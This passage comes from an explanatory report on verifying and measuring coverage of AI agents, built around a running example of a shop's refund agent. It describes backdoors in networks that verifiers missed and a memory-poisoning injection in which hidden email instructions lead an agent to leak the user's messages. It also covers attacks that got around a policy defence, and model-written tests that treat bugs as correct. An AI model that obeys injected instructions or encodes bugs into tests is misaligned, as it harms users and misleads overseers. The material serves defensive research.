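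Murray then altered the network for handwritten digits by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the addition in the output layer. In real arithmetic this has almost no effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding removes much of the useful detail before the cancellation. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that received a different label. Murray also refuted 7.9% of the certificates for a classifier of colour photographs altered in a similar way.

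Rounding is therefore a minor concern if the shop trains the network itself, but a serious one if it downloads the network from a stranger. Szász and colleagues also built networks with backdoors that depend on the machine running them. A sum like the one above can act as a switch because its result depends on the machine's arithmetic. All the verifiers they tested missed these backdoors. In Krentsel and colleagues' scheme, this is a model gap because the environment model assumed the wrong arithmetic.

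Murray fixes this with a check that requires a larger margin. The score difference must exceed *L*ε plus a bound on the rounding error at every nearby input. The new check rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and its drawbacks were small on every model except the colour-photograph one. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but a separate, unverified Python program performs the check.

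In principle, engineers could avoid the mismatch by verifying the network's actual code with general software verifiers. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest.

### Proofs about language models

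Some researchers try to shorten proofs about language models by first understanding how the models work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that pick the largest number from a list. Running such a model on every possible list proves its accuracy. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64.

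Suppose researchers discover that the model gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it. They can write a program that checks from the parameters how far this explanation holds and calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the aim as getting the tightest possible bound from a proof that needs as little computation as possible. These aims conflict because a proof that needs less computation leaves out more detail and usually guarantees a lower accuracy.

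Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding shortens the proofs. They also found an obstacle, which they call "compounding structureless errors". No explanation fits a network exactly, and a proof has to hold even if the leftover errors all add up in the worst direction. A thousand errors of up to 0.01 could total 10, although independent random errors of that size would typically total about 0.3. The team suggests using a typical case instead of the worst case, but the result would no longer be the same kind of proof.

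Later work obtained useful bounds for models that perform modular addition (adding on a clock face) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes the need to write proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper explores deriving proofs through a crosscoder, a second network trained to break the model's internal activity into simpler features. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of statement, such as that the parts of an input a model weights most heavily stay the same under any small change to that input. None of this work comes close to a proof about everything a commercial language model does.

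*BEAVER* (2025) gets further by estimating something narrower, which is how likely a model's response to one given prompt is to satisfy a rule that a program can check. A language model writes in small pieces and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, so a verifier can follow the possible continuations and add up their probabilities without sampling.

Suppose the rule is that the refund agent never proposes more than 100. After some exploration, the responses found to obey the rule might have a total probability of 0.70, and those found to break it 0.02, leaving 0.28 unexplored. The probability that a response obeys the rule is then between 0.70 and 0.98. Exploring more branches can only narrow this range, so the shop can stop at any time and still have a valid bound.

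This approach can find violations so rare that a sample would probably miss them. With the same budget, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sound method based on sampling. But the bound covers only the exact prompt analysed, so it doesn't apply when a customer words the request differently. It also assumes that the model in use assigns the same probabilities as the model the shop analysed.

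### Why nobody can state "harmless" as a theorem

The rule about amounts can be proved because a program can check it. Harmlessness and honesty have no accepted definition that a program could check. *Science of Safe AI* reports that its workshop participants' descriptions of safety ranged from a car never exceeding the speed limit, which formal verification can handle, to "bad things do not happen". The report adds that meaning-based properties typically have no analytical form, and that the same action can be a nuisance in one setting and a catastrophe in another.

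*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a goal for a robot, such as "do not harm humans", is often too ambiguous to formalise, and that the network's inputs are pixels, which mean nothing individually. Someone would have to define which pixel patterns show a person in danger. Honesty is also hard to formalise, because a definition would probably have to refer to what the model treats as true as well as to what it writes.

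For the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP, researchers replace a property about meaning with a geometric one. One classifier recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. A language model turns each sentence and several rewordings of it into points in a 30-dimensional space. The property is that the classifier gives the same label to every point in the smallest box containing these points. Across the boxes for this classifier and one for medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved the property for 418 and found counterexamples in the other 662.

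Those counterexamples are points that may not correspond to any sentence. A user may also find a rewording that falls outside the box. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the points or the chatbot's eventual answer.

Zheng and colleagues propose placing a symbolic description, such as a list of the objects in a scene and their positions, between the network and the rest of the system. Engineers can then state rules about people and distances instead of pixels. They can prove that the planner keeps its distance from people if the description is accurate, and separately assess how often the description is accurate. Because it will sometimes be wrong, Zheng and colleagues also want systems to check their assumptions during operation and switch to a safer mode when an assumption fails.

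Our shop could do the same on a small scale. Ordinary code could permit a refund for damage only if the photo network labels the item "broken", and a proof could show that the code always follows this rule. The code could still follow the rule and permit a refund for an intact vase that the network had mislabeled as "broken".

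## How is coverage measured?

Each of the shop's proofs and tests reaches only part of the refund agent. Engineers measure this as coverage, the share of a stated set that the evidence reaches. The set can consist of lines of code, inputs, requirements, call sequences or routes to harm.

A coverage percentage means little unless the report names the set it was measured over. If the shop's tests run every line of the gate and no other code, they cover 100% of the gate's 100 lines but only 5% of the 2,000 lines of ordinary code, and the learned model has no lines to count. A tool can also calculate the percentage correctly for the wrong set. For example, a report of 100% line coverage for the shop could come from a tool that someone had set up to measure only the gate. *Silent Success* (2026) describes nine cases in which people took a check to support a stronger claim than it did, including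 a release check that passed although parts of it had never run. In seven of the nine, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the mistake. None of the tools the paper surveys can establish that the set it is given is the one the claim is about.

### Statements, branches and conditions

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes that the tests trigger at the points where the program can continue in more than one way. Both can reach 100% on a program with a serious fault. For example, suppose a programmer tests the faulty gate that compares before it adds, first with a total of 50 and a request for 10, then with a total of 120 and a request for 10. The gate rightly approves the first request and refuses the second. These two tests run every statement and both branches, but they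 miss the fault, which a case such as a total of 80 and a request for 30 would expose.

Some decisions combine several conditions. Suppose the shop permits a refund for damage only if

*A* and (*B* or *C*),

where *A* means that the order exists, *B* that the photo network labels the item "broken", and *C* that a member of staff has confirmed the damage. One permitted refund and one refused refund are enough for branch coverage, even if *C* is false in both tests. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result on its own. If TTF stands for a test in which *A* and *B* are true and *C* is false, the four tests TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT are enough:

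| Condition | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | TTF | FTF |
| *B* | TTF | TFF |
| *C* | TFT | TFF |

The two tests in each row differ in only one condition, so that condition must have changed the result. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that a decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. The tutorial's data on airborne software include two expressions with 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests per second, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

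MC/DC leaves some combinations untested. None of the shop's four tests makes both *B* and *C* true. If a programmer had written "exactly one of *B* and *C*" instead of "*B* or *C*", all four tests would still pass, but the shop would refuse customers when both the network and a staff member had confirmed the damage.

The figure also depends on how the programmer arranges the code. Gay, Rajan and colleagues warn in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* that restructuring a program can "cheat" the measure. Suppose the shop's code first stores the result of "*B* or *C*" as *D* and then checks "*A* and *D*". The three tests TTF, FFT and TFF now achieve MC/DC for both expressions. But *C* is true only in FFT, where the order doesn't exist, so the shop refuses the refund whatever *C* is. A program that ignored *C* would therefore pass all three tests.

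### How well code coverage predicts fault detection

A test cannot expose a fault in code that it never runs, so low coverage is a clear warning, but high coverage is harder to interpret. *Silent Success* recounts how Inozemtseva and Holmes measured 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. Larger suites tend to cover more code and find more faults, so the researchers controlled for size. The remaining correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate, and they advised against using coverage as a quality target.

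*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study of 100 open-source Java projects that found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. However, a popular project may collect more bug reports than a badly tested one that few people use, which weakens this evidence against coverage. The paper also summarises a study in which fault detection improved significantly only once coverage was already high.

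*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines whether the older results apply to tests written by language models. Eleven models wrote about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, some from the buggy code and some from the repaired code. When the models worked from repaired code, those whose tests covered more branches also detected more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, though this is based on only 13 model settings. Among test suites from the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models worked from buggy code, coverage was a poor guide to bug detection in every comparison.

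One reason is that a model can treat a bug as the intended behaviour. A Java method in the study wrongly treated two identical texts as different if the program stored them as different data types. A model given this code wrote a test that required the wrong answer. Such a test raises coverage but fails as soon as someone repairs the bug. An AI agent that read our faulty gate could reach 100% coverage with tests that require the gate to approve 30 at a total of 80.

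Coverage is also uninformative when every test suite covers nearly all of the code. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage was close to 100%, but the share of planted faults that the tests caught varied, and the correlation between the two was only 0.11.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) instead measures how many of the requirements in a prompt are covered by tests of the program a model writes from it. On one benchmark, with three tests, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by 15 or 39 percentage points, depending on which language model measured the coverage. On a second benchmark, the gain was 7 to 9 points. The gain shrank on both benchmarks as the number of tests grew.

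### Neurons and scenarios

Code coverage is almost useless for a learned model. A typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one photograph can run every line of code, whether or not the network labels it correctly. *DeepXplore* (2017) showed that ten random inputs covered 100% of the code in each of 15 networks.

*DeepXplore* proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is

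(neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input) / (all neurons).

The same ten inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons. Neuron coverage captures some of the variety among inputs. In a network for handwritten digits, two images of the same digit activated about 84 neurons each and shared 74 of them, while images of different digits shared 46. But coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

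Researchers soon doubted that higher neuron coverage made tests better. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found because the tests also searched for inputs that fool the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues then generated 2,095 test suites while deliberately raising neuron coverage. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with defect detection in only 2 of their 64 results, and a negative one in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the test images less natural.

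Later measures have had problems too. One of the most prominent, NLC, uses the variance of each neuron's outputs and how different neurons' outputs vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower it. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding inputs that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC also has no maximum, so it can't be expressed as a percentage. Its designers suggested ignoring inputs that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests.

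In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested NLC and several other measures on language models such as BERT and Llama 2. They made small changes to 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, such as turning "medicine" into "medicwne". Some changes caused errors and others were harmless. Adding the texts that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding the harmless ones, so nearly all the increase came from the texts being new. The measures were better at tracking how diverse the texts were, which they did in 26 of 33 configurations.

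According to Zheng and colleagues, attention is shifting to scenario-semantic coverage, which counts situations that people can describe. For a robot, these are combinations of objects, positions, movements and surrounding conditions. Our shop could distinguish 5 reasons for a refund, 4 languages and 3 ranges of amounts, which gives 60 combinations. Tests that include 45 of them cover 75%. If the missing combinations include a late delivery described in Portuguese with a refund above 50, staff can write a test for it, whereas an inactive neuron doesn't show them which situation to test.

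The 75% is a share of combinations, and the 15 untested ones might make up 1% of real conversations or half of them. A single test conversation also shows very little about how often a combination fails. To support the claim that each of the 60 combinations fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, the shop would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure for each, or 180,000 in total.

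### Behaviour that no test has shown yet

A list of scenarios leaves out whatever its authors failed to think of. Fuzzing offers a way to estimate how much is missing, based on the behaviours that have appeared only once. If *n* inputs have produced *f*₁ behaviours that each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is roughly

*f*₁ / *n*.

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It treats each of the *n* inputs as equally likely to have come last. The last input shows something new only if no other input showed the same behaviour, which is true of exactly *f*₁ of the inputs, so the estimate is *f*₁/*n*. For example, if a fuzzer has sent 10,000 inputs to the shop's parser and 5 routes through the code have appeared only once, the estimate is 5/10,000, so the shop can expect about one new route in the next 2,000 inputs.

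The shop could apply the same idea to conversations. If staff sort 3,000 of them by the customer's story and find 12 stories that occur only once, about 0.4% of future conversations should involve a story they haven't seen.

The argument requires independent inputs from an unchanging source. A fuzzer that steers towards new code keeps changing its source, which can bias the estimate. Some behaviours may also remain unseen when the estimate is 0. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 10,000.

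The estimate also depends on what counts as a behaviour. If the fuzzer only distinguishes between the gate's two branches, the estimate drops to 0 once each branch has run twice. But the overflow takes the ordinary approval branch, so the fuzzer would not count it as a new behaviour even if it happened.

### Coverage of a proof

The theorem about the gate holds for every list of requests, so counting inputs doesn't help measure its coverage. It is more useful to ask which code and assumptions the proof depends on, and how much of the program's behaviour the theorem determines.

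Removing or changing something and checking the proof again helps to show what the proof covers. The general version of the theorem assumes that the starting total *s* is at most 100. Without that assumption the proof fails, because a run that starts at 150 stays at 150 even if the gate refuses everything. The shop therefore has to make sure that the ledger never starts the day above 100. By contrast, changing the payment client does not affect the proof, because the definitions of `step` and `run` do not include that code.

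Deliberate faults can also show whether the specification is strong enough. The shop's specification has two theorems so far. One limits the total to 100, and the other requires `step` to add the amount whenever the new total would be at most 100. Now change the last word of `step` from `total` to `0`:

```
def step (total amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  if total + amount ≤ 100 then total + amount else 0
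```

This mutant resets the day's total to 0 whenever it refuses a request. After approving refunds of 60 and 30, it refuses one of 20 and resets the total, so it can approve another 100. The shop pays out 190, yet both theorems hold, because the recorded total never exceeds 100 and the mutant adds every amount it should.

The specification is missing a third theorem, that `step` returns *total* whenever *total* + *amount* > 100. The mutant violates this theorem. The second and third theorems together determine the result of `step` for every input, so no mutant that behaves differently can satisfy both. The test of `run` on 60, 30 and 20 would also have exposed this mutant, because the mutant changes the result to 0.

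*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) measures a specification's completeness as the percentage of mutants that violate it, leaving out mutants that behave like the original program. In a small comparison with human judgement, specifications that people considered complete scored 91% on average, and those they considered incomplete scored 77%. The average for a set of specifications can still mislead. One language model scored 100% for completeness, but only 0.1% of its specifications passed verification, or about one for the 700 programs in the benchmark.

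### How aviation rules join proof and test

Aviation authorities have long had to decide how much coverage is enough. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, ties the answer to the severity of a failure. An assessment of the whole system gives each piece of software a level, and the level determines which kinds of code coverage the tests must achieve. Hayhurst and colleagues list the same demands for its predecessor, DO-178B:

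| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statements, decisions (branches) and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | Statements |
| D | Minor | None, but tests must cover the high-level requirements |

NASA similarly requires 100% MC/DC for safety-critical components.

Under the aviation standard, developers have to write the tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code the tests ran. Tests written from the code could reach 100% even if the code left out a requirement. For example, if a programmer had forgotten the shop's daily limit, a tester working from the code would find nothing about it there. When requirements-based tests don't run some of the code, the developer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

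A proof runs no code, so these percentages do not apply to it. Since 2011 a supplement called DO-333 has allowed developers to replace some tests with proofs. As Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain, developers who do this must meet four conditions in place of code coverage. The gate could meet them as follows:

| Condition | What it would mean for the gate |
|---|---|
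| Proofs fully cover each requirement, and the developer has justified every assumption | All three theorems have proofs, and the shop has made sure that the gate handles one request at a time |
| The set of requirements is complete | The theorems determine the result of both approvals and refusals |
| There is no unintended data flow | The decision depends on the total and the amount, and on nothing else, such as the customer's name |
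| There is no extraneous code | Nobody has left in a test mode that approves everything |

The second condition would have exposed the missing theorem about refusals, because the original two theorems did not determine the result for every input. It would not reveal a limit per customer that the owner wanted but never mentioned. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. Formal tools can check the flow of data, but people have to look for extraneous code, because any practical tool would miss some of it.

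Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes each C function's requirements as logical formulas, and a tool tries to prove that the function meets them. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than testing each function, especially when engineers have to verify the software again after a change. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller use a flight guidance system to show what evidence other kinds of formal methods could supply.

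Moy and Ledinot also report that from 1992, when DO-178B appeared, to 2013, nobody attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. That record is impressive, but the standard requires much besides coverage, so we can't tell how much MC/DC contributed. The record also excludes deaths caused by software that correctly implemented a wrong requirement.

Software that has been formally verified still needs testing. Airbus proves properties of the source code, but an aircraft runs the compiled program, so engineers also analyse whether the compiler preserves those properties. They also test the integrated software, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation on the draft rules, states that some testing is always necessary. Under that draft, developers who rely on any tests to show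 that the compiled program meets its requirements must also measure code coverage in the usual way.

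## Which paths are critical, and how much of them is covered?

The aviation standard bases its coverage requirements on how much harm a failure could do. To do the same for the refund agent, the shop has to know which parts of the system can cause serious harm. A critical path is a route through the system that can lead to a specific harm. Engineers find these paths by naming the harm and working backwards to its causes.

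The harm here is that the shop pays out more than 100 in a day. The gate theorem bounds only the approved total, so it doesn't rule this out.

### Working backwards from the harm

One way to work backwards is to draw a fault tree. The analyst writes the harm at the top and its possible causes below it, joined by OR if any one of them is enough and by AND if all of them have to occur. The analyst then does the same for each cause, until every branch ends in an event that someone can check or prevent. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* associates fault trees with fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, where components behave predictably. A learned model does not, but the shop can still use a fault tree if it assumes that the model may call any of its tools with any input.

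The top of the shop's tree follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that every payment belongs to a refund the gate approved that day, that the payment client pays no refund twice, and that it never pays more than the approved amount. Then

money paid out ≤ total approved ≤ 100.

The harm can therefore come about in only four ways:

- Excess approval: the gate approves more than 100 in total.
- Overpayment: the client pays more for a refund than the gate approved.
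- Double payment: the client pays an approved refund twice.
- Bulk refund: the client pays refunds that the gate never saw.

The last of these is possible because the payment client has a function for refunding many customers at once, which staff use after a faulty delivery. The function takes a list of customers and amounts and pays them all without calling the gate. The agent can also call this function as a tool. One call with two refunds of 60 pays out 120, while the ledger still shows 0.

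A double payment happens only when the client sends a refund of 30, the bank's reply gets lost, the client sends the refund again, and the bank fails to recognise the repeat. Engineers call this a minimal cut set, meaning a set of events that together cause the harm but would not if any one were missing. For the bulk refund, the set contains only the agent's call, so that call is enough to cause the harm.

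Another method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from who controls what. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it as a chain from losses to hazards, to unsafe control actions, to the constraints that prevent them. For each command, the analyst considers what happens if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or goes on too long. Considering a "pay" command that comes when it shouldn't leads the analyst to the bulk refund. Considering bad timing in the ledger's command to record a refund leads to the case where two copies of the gate read the same total. A fault tree that lists only broken parts could miss this case, because both copies work as designed.

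Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to agents and give an example in which every tool works but the agent still causes harm. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. From this harm, the researchers derive a rule that no email may contain details that should be kept private from its recipient. They then model the agent in Alloy, a tool that tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without such rules and none with them. This result covers only short sequences in a model of the agent, not a running agent.

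Both methods can miss a route that the analyst doesn't know about. A design diagram of the refund agent would probably show the model, parser, gate, ledger and payment client, but no bulk function. So the shop has to use the code and access rights to list every function that can move money, everything that can call those functions, and everyone who holds the bank credentials. A language model could help draw up the list, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

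The list of four also assumes that only the payment client can move money. An employee who pays refunds through online banking would be a fifth route. The list further assumes that each payment is approved and paid on the same day. If the gate approves 100 just before midnight and the bank pays it just after, the shop can pay out 200 the next day even though the gate approved only 100 on each day.

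### Three coverage figures

Suppose that the shop has proved both the gate and the ledger correct. It can now report its coverage in at least three ways:

| What the shop counts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of ordinary code | 400 of 2,000 | 20% |
| Parts of the system | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Routes to the harm that cross the gate | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The first two figures can rise without making the shop any safer from this harm. Also proving the parser correct would raise coverage to 45% of the lines and 60% of the parts, but a parser that misreads an amount can't cause an excess payout as long as the client pays the amount the gate approved. Taking the bulk function away from the agent would close an open route without changing either figure.

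The 75% is closer to what the owner wants to know, but it doesn't mean the shop is 75% safe, because a dishonest customer who can talk the agent into a bulk refund doesn't need the other routes. The figure also depends on how the analyst divides the routes. Splitting excess approval into "one large refund" and "many small refunds" would raise it to 80% without any change to the software.

A route can also cross the gate and still cause harm. For example, the gate may work correctly, but the client then pays the approved refund twice.

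The owner needs to know whether this condition is true:

for every route to the harm, at least one barrier on that route holds against it.

A single open route makes the condition false, however much of the rest the shop has proved.

### What supports each step

To check the condition, the shop can list what each step of each route must do and any evidence that it does. Suppose the shop has tested the payment client but not proved it correct.

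| Route | Step | Claim needed | Evidence | Assumptions | Still unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except bulk refund | Model and parser | None; the gate may receive any request | None needed | No other way to reach the client | Whether refunds are justified |
| All except bulk refund | Gate | Approves only if the new total is at most 100 | Proof | True total from the ledger; one request at a time | Two copies running at once |
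| All except bulk refund | Ledger | Returns the day's true total | Proof | Storage keeps what the ledger writes | An old backup restored during the day |
| Overpayment | Payment client | Pays no more than the approved amount | Property-based tests | Generator reaches the amounts that cause trouble | Amounts it never produced |
| Double payment | Payment client | Pays each approved refund once | Property-based tests with simulated network failures | Simulated bank behaves like the real one | Failures nobody simulated |
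| Bulk refund | Model | Never makes a call that takes the day's payout above 100 | At best, sampled conversations | Customers resemble the sample and don't attack | Any story that persuades the model |
| Bulk refund | Bulk function | Pays only what the gate approved | None; the claim is false | – | The whole route |

The learned model's behaviour is the only possible barrier on the bulk-refund route. The shop can measure how often this barrier fails but has no proof that it will hold.

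The proofs' assumptions also need support. The gate's proof assumes that the total is correct, which the ledger's proof shows. It also assumes that the gate handles one request at a time, but no row shows this, so someone has to check how the shop runs the gate.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) proposes a similar record for each unit of work in safety-critical engineering. Each record includes the requirement, any formal version of it, the evidence, the resulting guarantee and a fallback in case the evidence is insufficient. Every guarantee holds only if the inputs are valid. In a trial on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, some stress values looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that a finer calculation would give the same answer. Those results did not pass and went to an engineer for judgement.

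To repair the bulk-refund route, the shop can remove the function from the agent's tools and test this by attempting the call with the agent's credentials. It can instead change the function so that each refund goes through the gate, or ask the bank to limit payments from the account to 100 a day. The bank's limit would apply to all four routes, and to any route through that account that the shop has overlooked, but staff would then need another account for genuine bulk refunds.

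### Permission layers with proofs

Several research systems put a permission layer with machine-checked proofs between a language model and its tools, much like the refund gate. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes one such layer, written in Lean. LeanGuard allows a tool call only if some rule permits it, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies and all the rules evaluate without error. Rules can refer to earlier events, for example to require that the customer has confirmed an exchange. A theorem shows that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies a separate definition of what the policy means.

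Five Qwen models acted as customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company in tests of LeanGuard. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With it, they carried out none, and the 1,702 calls it stopped never ran. The guarantee assumes that LeanGuard receives correct facts and that every consequential call passes through it. For example, the shop could still lose money if its bulk-refund function were outside LeanGuard, even though the theorem would remain true.

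*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a layer that also limits how often an agent may do something. Its Lean core deducts from a quota before the tool runs, so a failed attempt still counts. The application has to declare what each tool does. When the declaration for a batch tool left out some of its effects, the layer allowed an undeclared deletion. The shop could make the same mistake by declaring the bulk function as a single refund.

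A change in permissions can also open a new route. In an example from Agenra, an agent may delete A once and B once. The layer searches its permissions in order and uses the first that fits, starting with the one for B. If the owner widens that permission to cover both objects, the agent can delete A twice, once under each permission. Deleting A and then B, which used to work, now fails because deleting A uses up the widened permission. The shop must therefore check its routes again after every change to the agent's permissions.

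### What PerMIT proves and what it measured

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's long-term memory, which can carry an attack from one conversation to a later one. For example, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent stores them. When the user later asks about their finances, the stored instructions can lead the agent to send the user's message to the attacker.

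PerMIT keeps such text away from the agent with access to tools. The agent receives only a handle, a label that stands for text it can't read, while a second model without tools searches the stored material. If the agent tries to use a hidden value, PerMIT displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or another model then accepts or rejects the value.

Two theorems checked in Lean describe what this achieves. The theorem on actions states that everything an agent passes to a sensitive tool is either text the user typed or a byte-for-byte match of a value the user approved for that tool. It assumes that an approval reflects what the user wants, but a model acting as verifier may misjudge this.

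The theorem on reasoning compares two runs with the same typed input, random choices and schedule, but different untrusted content. If *D* is the full record of what PerMIT displayed and what the user decided, and *B* is the agent's behaviour, then

*D*₁ = *D*₂ implies *B*₁ = *B*₂.

Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only by changing something in the record. Both theorems hold for runs of any length and any strategy the agent might follow, but they cover only a single user. PerMIT also lets users share memory and pool their approvals, but the results about sharing rest on simulations and pen-and-paper proofs.

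Jiang and colleagues list ten differences between the Lean model and the full design. Two make the theorems stronger, because in Lean the attacker controls the model that searches the memory and when pasted text arrives. Two concern how the Lean model represents decisions and which starting states it covers. Three concern approvals. The Lean model lets through one value at a time from a result with several values, treats an invalid selection as a choice of the first item, and doesn't keep approvals from an aborted call. The full design keeps those approvals, but only a proof on paper covers this case. Two more differences concern representation, such as extra fields in the decision history. The last is that Lean only partly covers some optional, stricter settings.

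Trying to prove the theorems also exposed mistakes in the design. For example, PerMIT's original design could have marked an approved value as trusted in place, which would have revealed an identifier that an attacker could influence. PerMIT now makes a fresh copy instead. But nobody has proved that the software in the experiments matches the Lean model. This gap is smaller for LeanGuard and Agenra because they run their Lean code to make the decisions.

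The experiments used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks on memory. For the four main models, attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time with ordinary memory and no defence. With PerMIT and a language model as verifier, no attack succeeded. This is only limited evidence for the verifiers, because even when PerMIT accepted every request, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, and never for two of the four models. For those two, the verifiers had no successful attack to prevent. The samples were probably small too. If each setup faced 20 attacks, as in the comparison runs that Jiang and colleagues examined in detail, observing no successful attacks only supports an upper limit of about 14% on the true success rate.

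The verifiers also rejected legitimate requests. Models that checked their own requests rejected 9% to 14% of the legitimate ones, and two small Qwen models rejected 8% to 32%.

In one of the comparison runs, attacks found a route around a barrier. Trojan Hippo includes a defence called "provable policy", which should block outgoing email once an agent has read untrusted content. With the model GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two memory setups. The email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one record, but the check on outgoing email consulted another. Jiang and colleagues point out that this was a fault in the implementation, not a counterexample to the policy.

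### A permission layer in commercial use

AWS's gate for AI agents has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the gate refuses any action that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding an action overrides any rule permitting it.

The rule language, Cedar, considers each request on its own, so the same request always gets the same answer regardless of what happened before (InfoQ, 2026). That makes the rules easier to analyse, but it means they can't enforce a daily limit. Before the rules take effect, AWS's software checks them for logical errors, such as a permission that requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status (AWS, *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*). The software can't find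 a payment function that the agent reaches outside AWS's gateway, because the gate only controls calls that go through the gateway. If the bulk function goes through the gateway, the shop can forbid it outright, and the gateway then leaves it off the list of tools that the agent sees.

AWS uses an extension of Cedar called Dogwood for rules about running totals. These rules count only actions from one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. When someone adds or changes such a rule, AWS ends the active sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. An edit at noon could therefore allow another 100 in the afternoon, even if the shop used one session for the whole day. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes the public Dogwood code as a reference version not meant for production. Existing proofs about Cedar's core don't automatically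 extend to these totals or to the software AWS runs to keep them.

### Permitted actions can still be unwise

A proof can show that a permission layer blocks every forbidden action, but not that the agent chooses well among the allowed ones. For example, the refund gate approves whichever request comes first, even if the customer who made it is lying and a later customer is honest.

In LeanGuard's tests, a language model acting as judge found a breach of the companies' written policies in 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard. With LeanGuard, it still found a breach in 5.6%, or 6.5% when LeanGuard explained its refusals to the agent. LeanGuard had allowed every call in those conversations. Sankar and colleagues reviewed 88 of these cases and found mistakes by the judge, but also requirements missing from the Lean rules and wrong records of customers' consent. The 5.6% and 6.5% figures are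 therefore not an accurate measure of unwise actions, though some of the breaches were real.

Harm can also come from what an agent writes. In a separate set of attacks on customer-service and travel agents, the attacks that worked only through the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of cases with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. A gate on refunds wouldn't stop the agent from promising a customer money that the shop doesn't owe.

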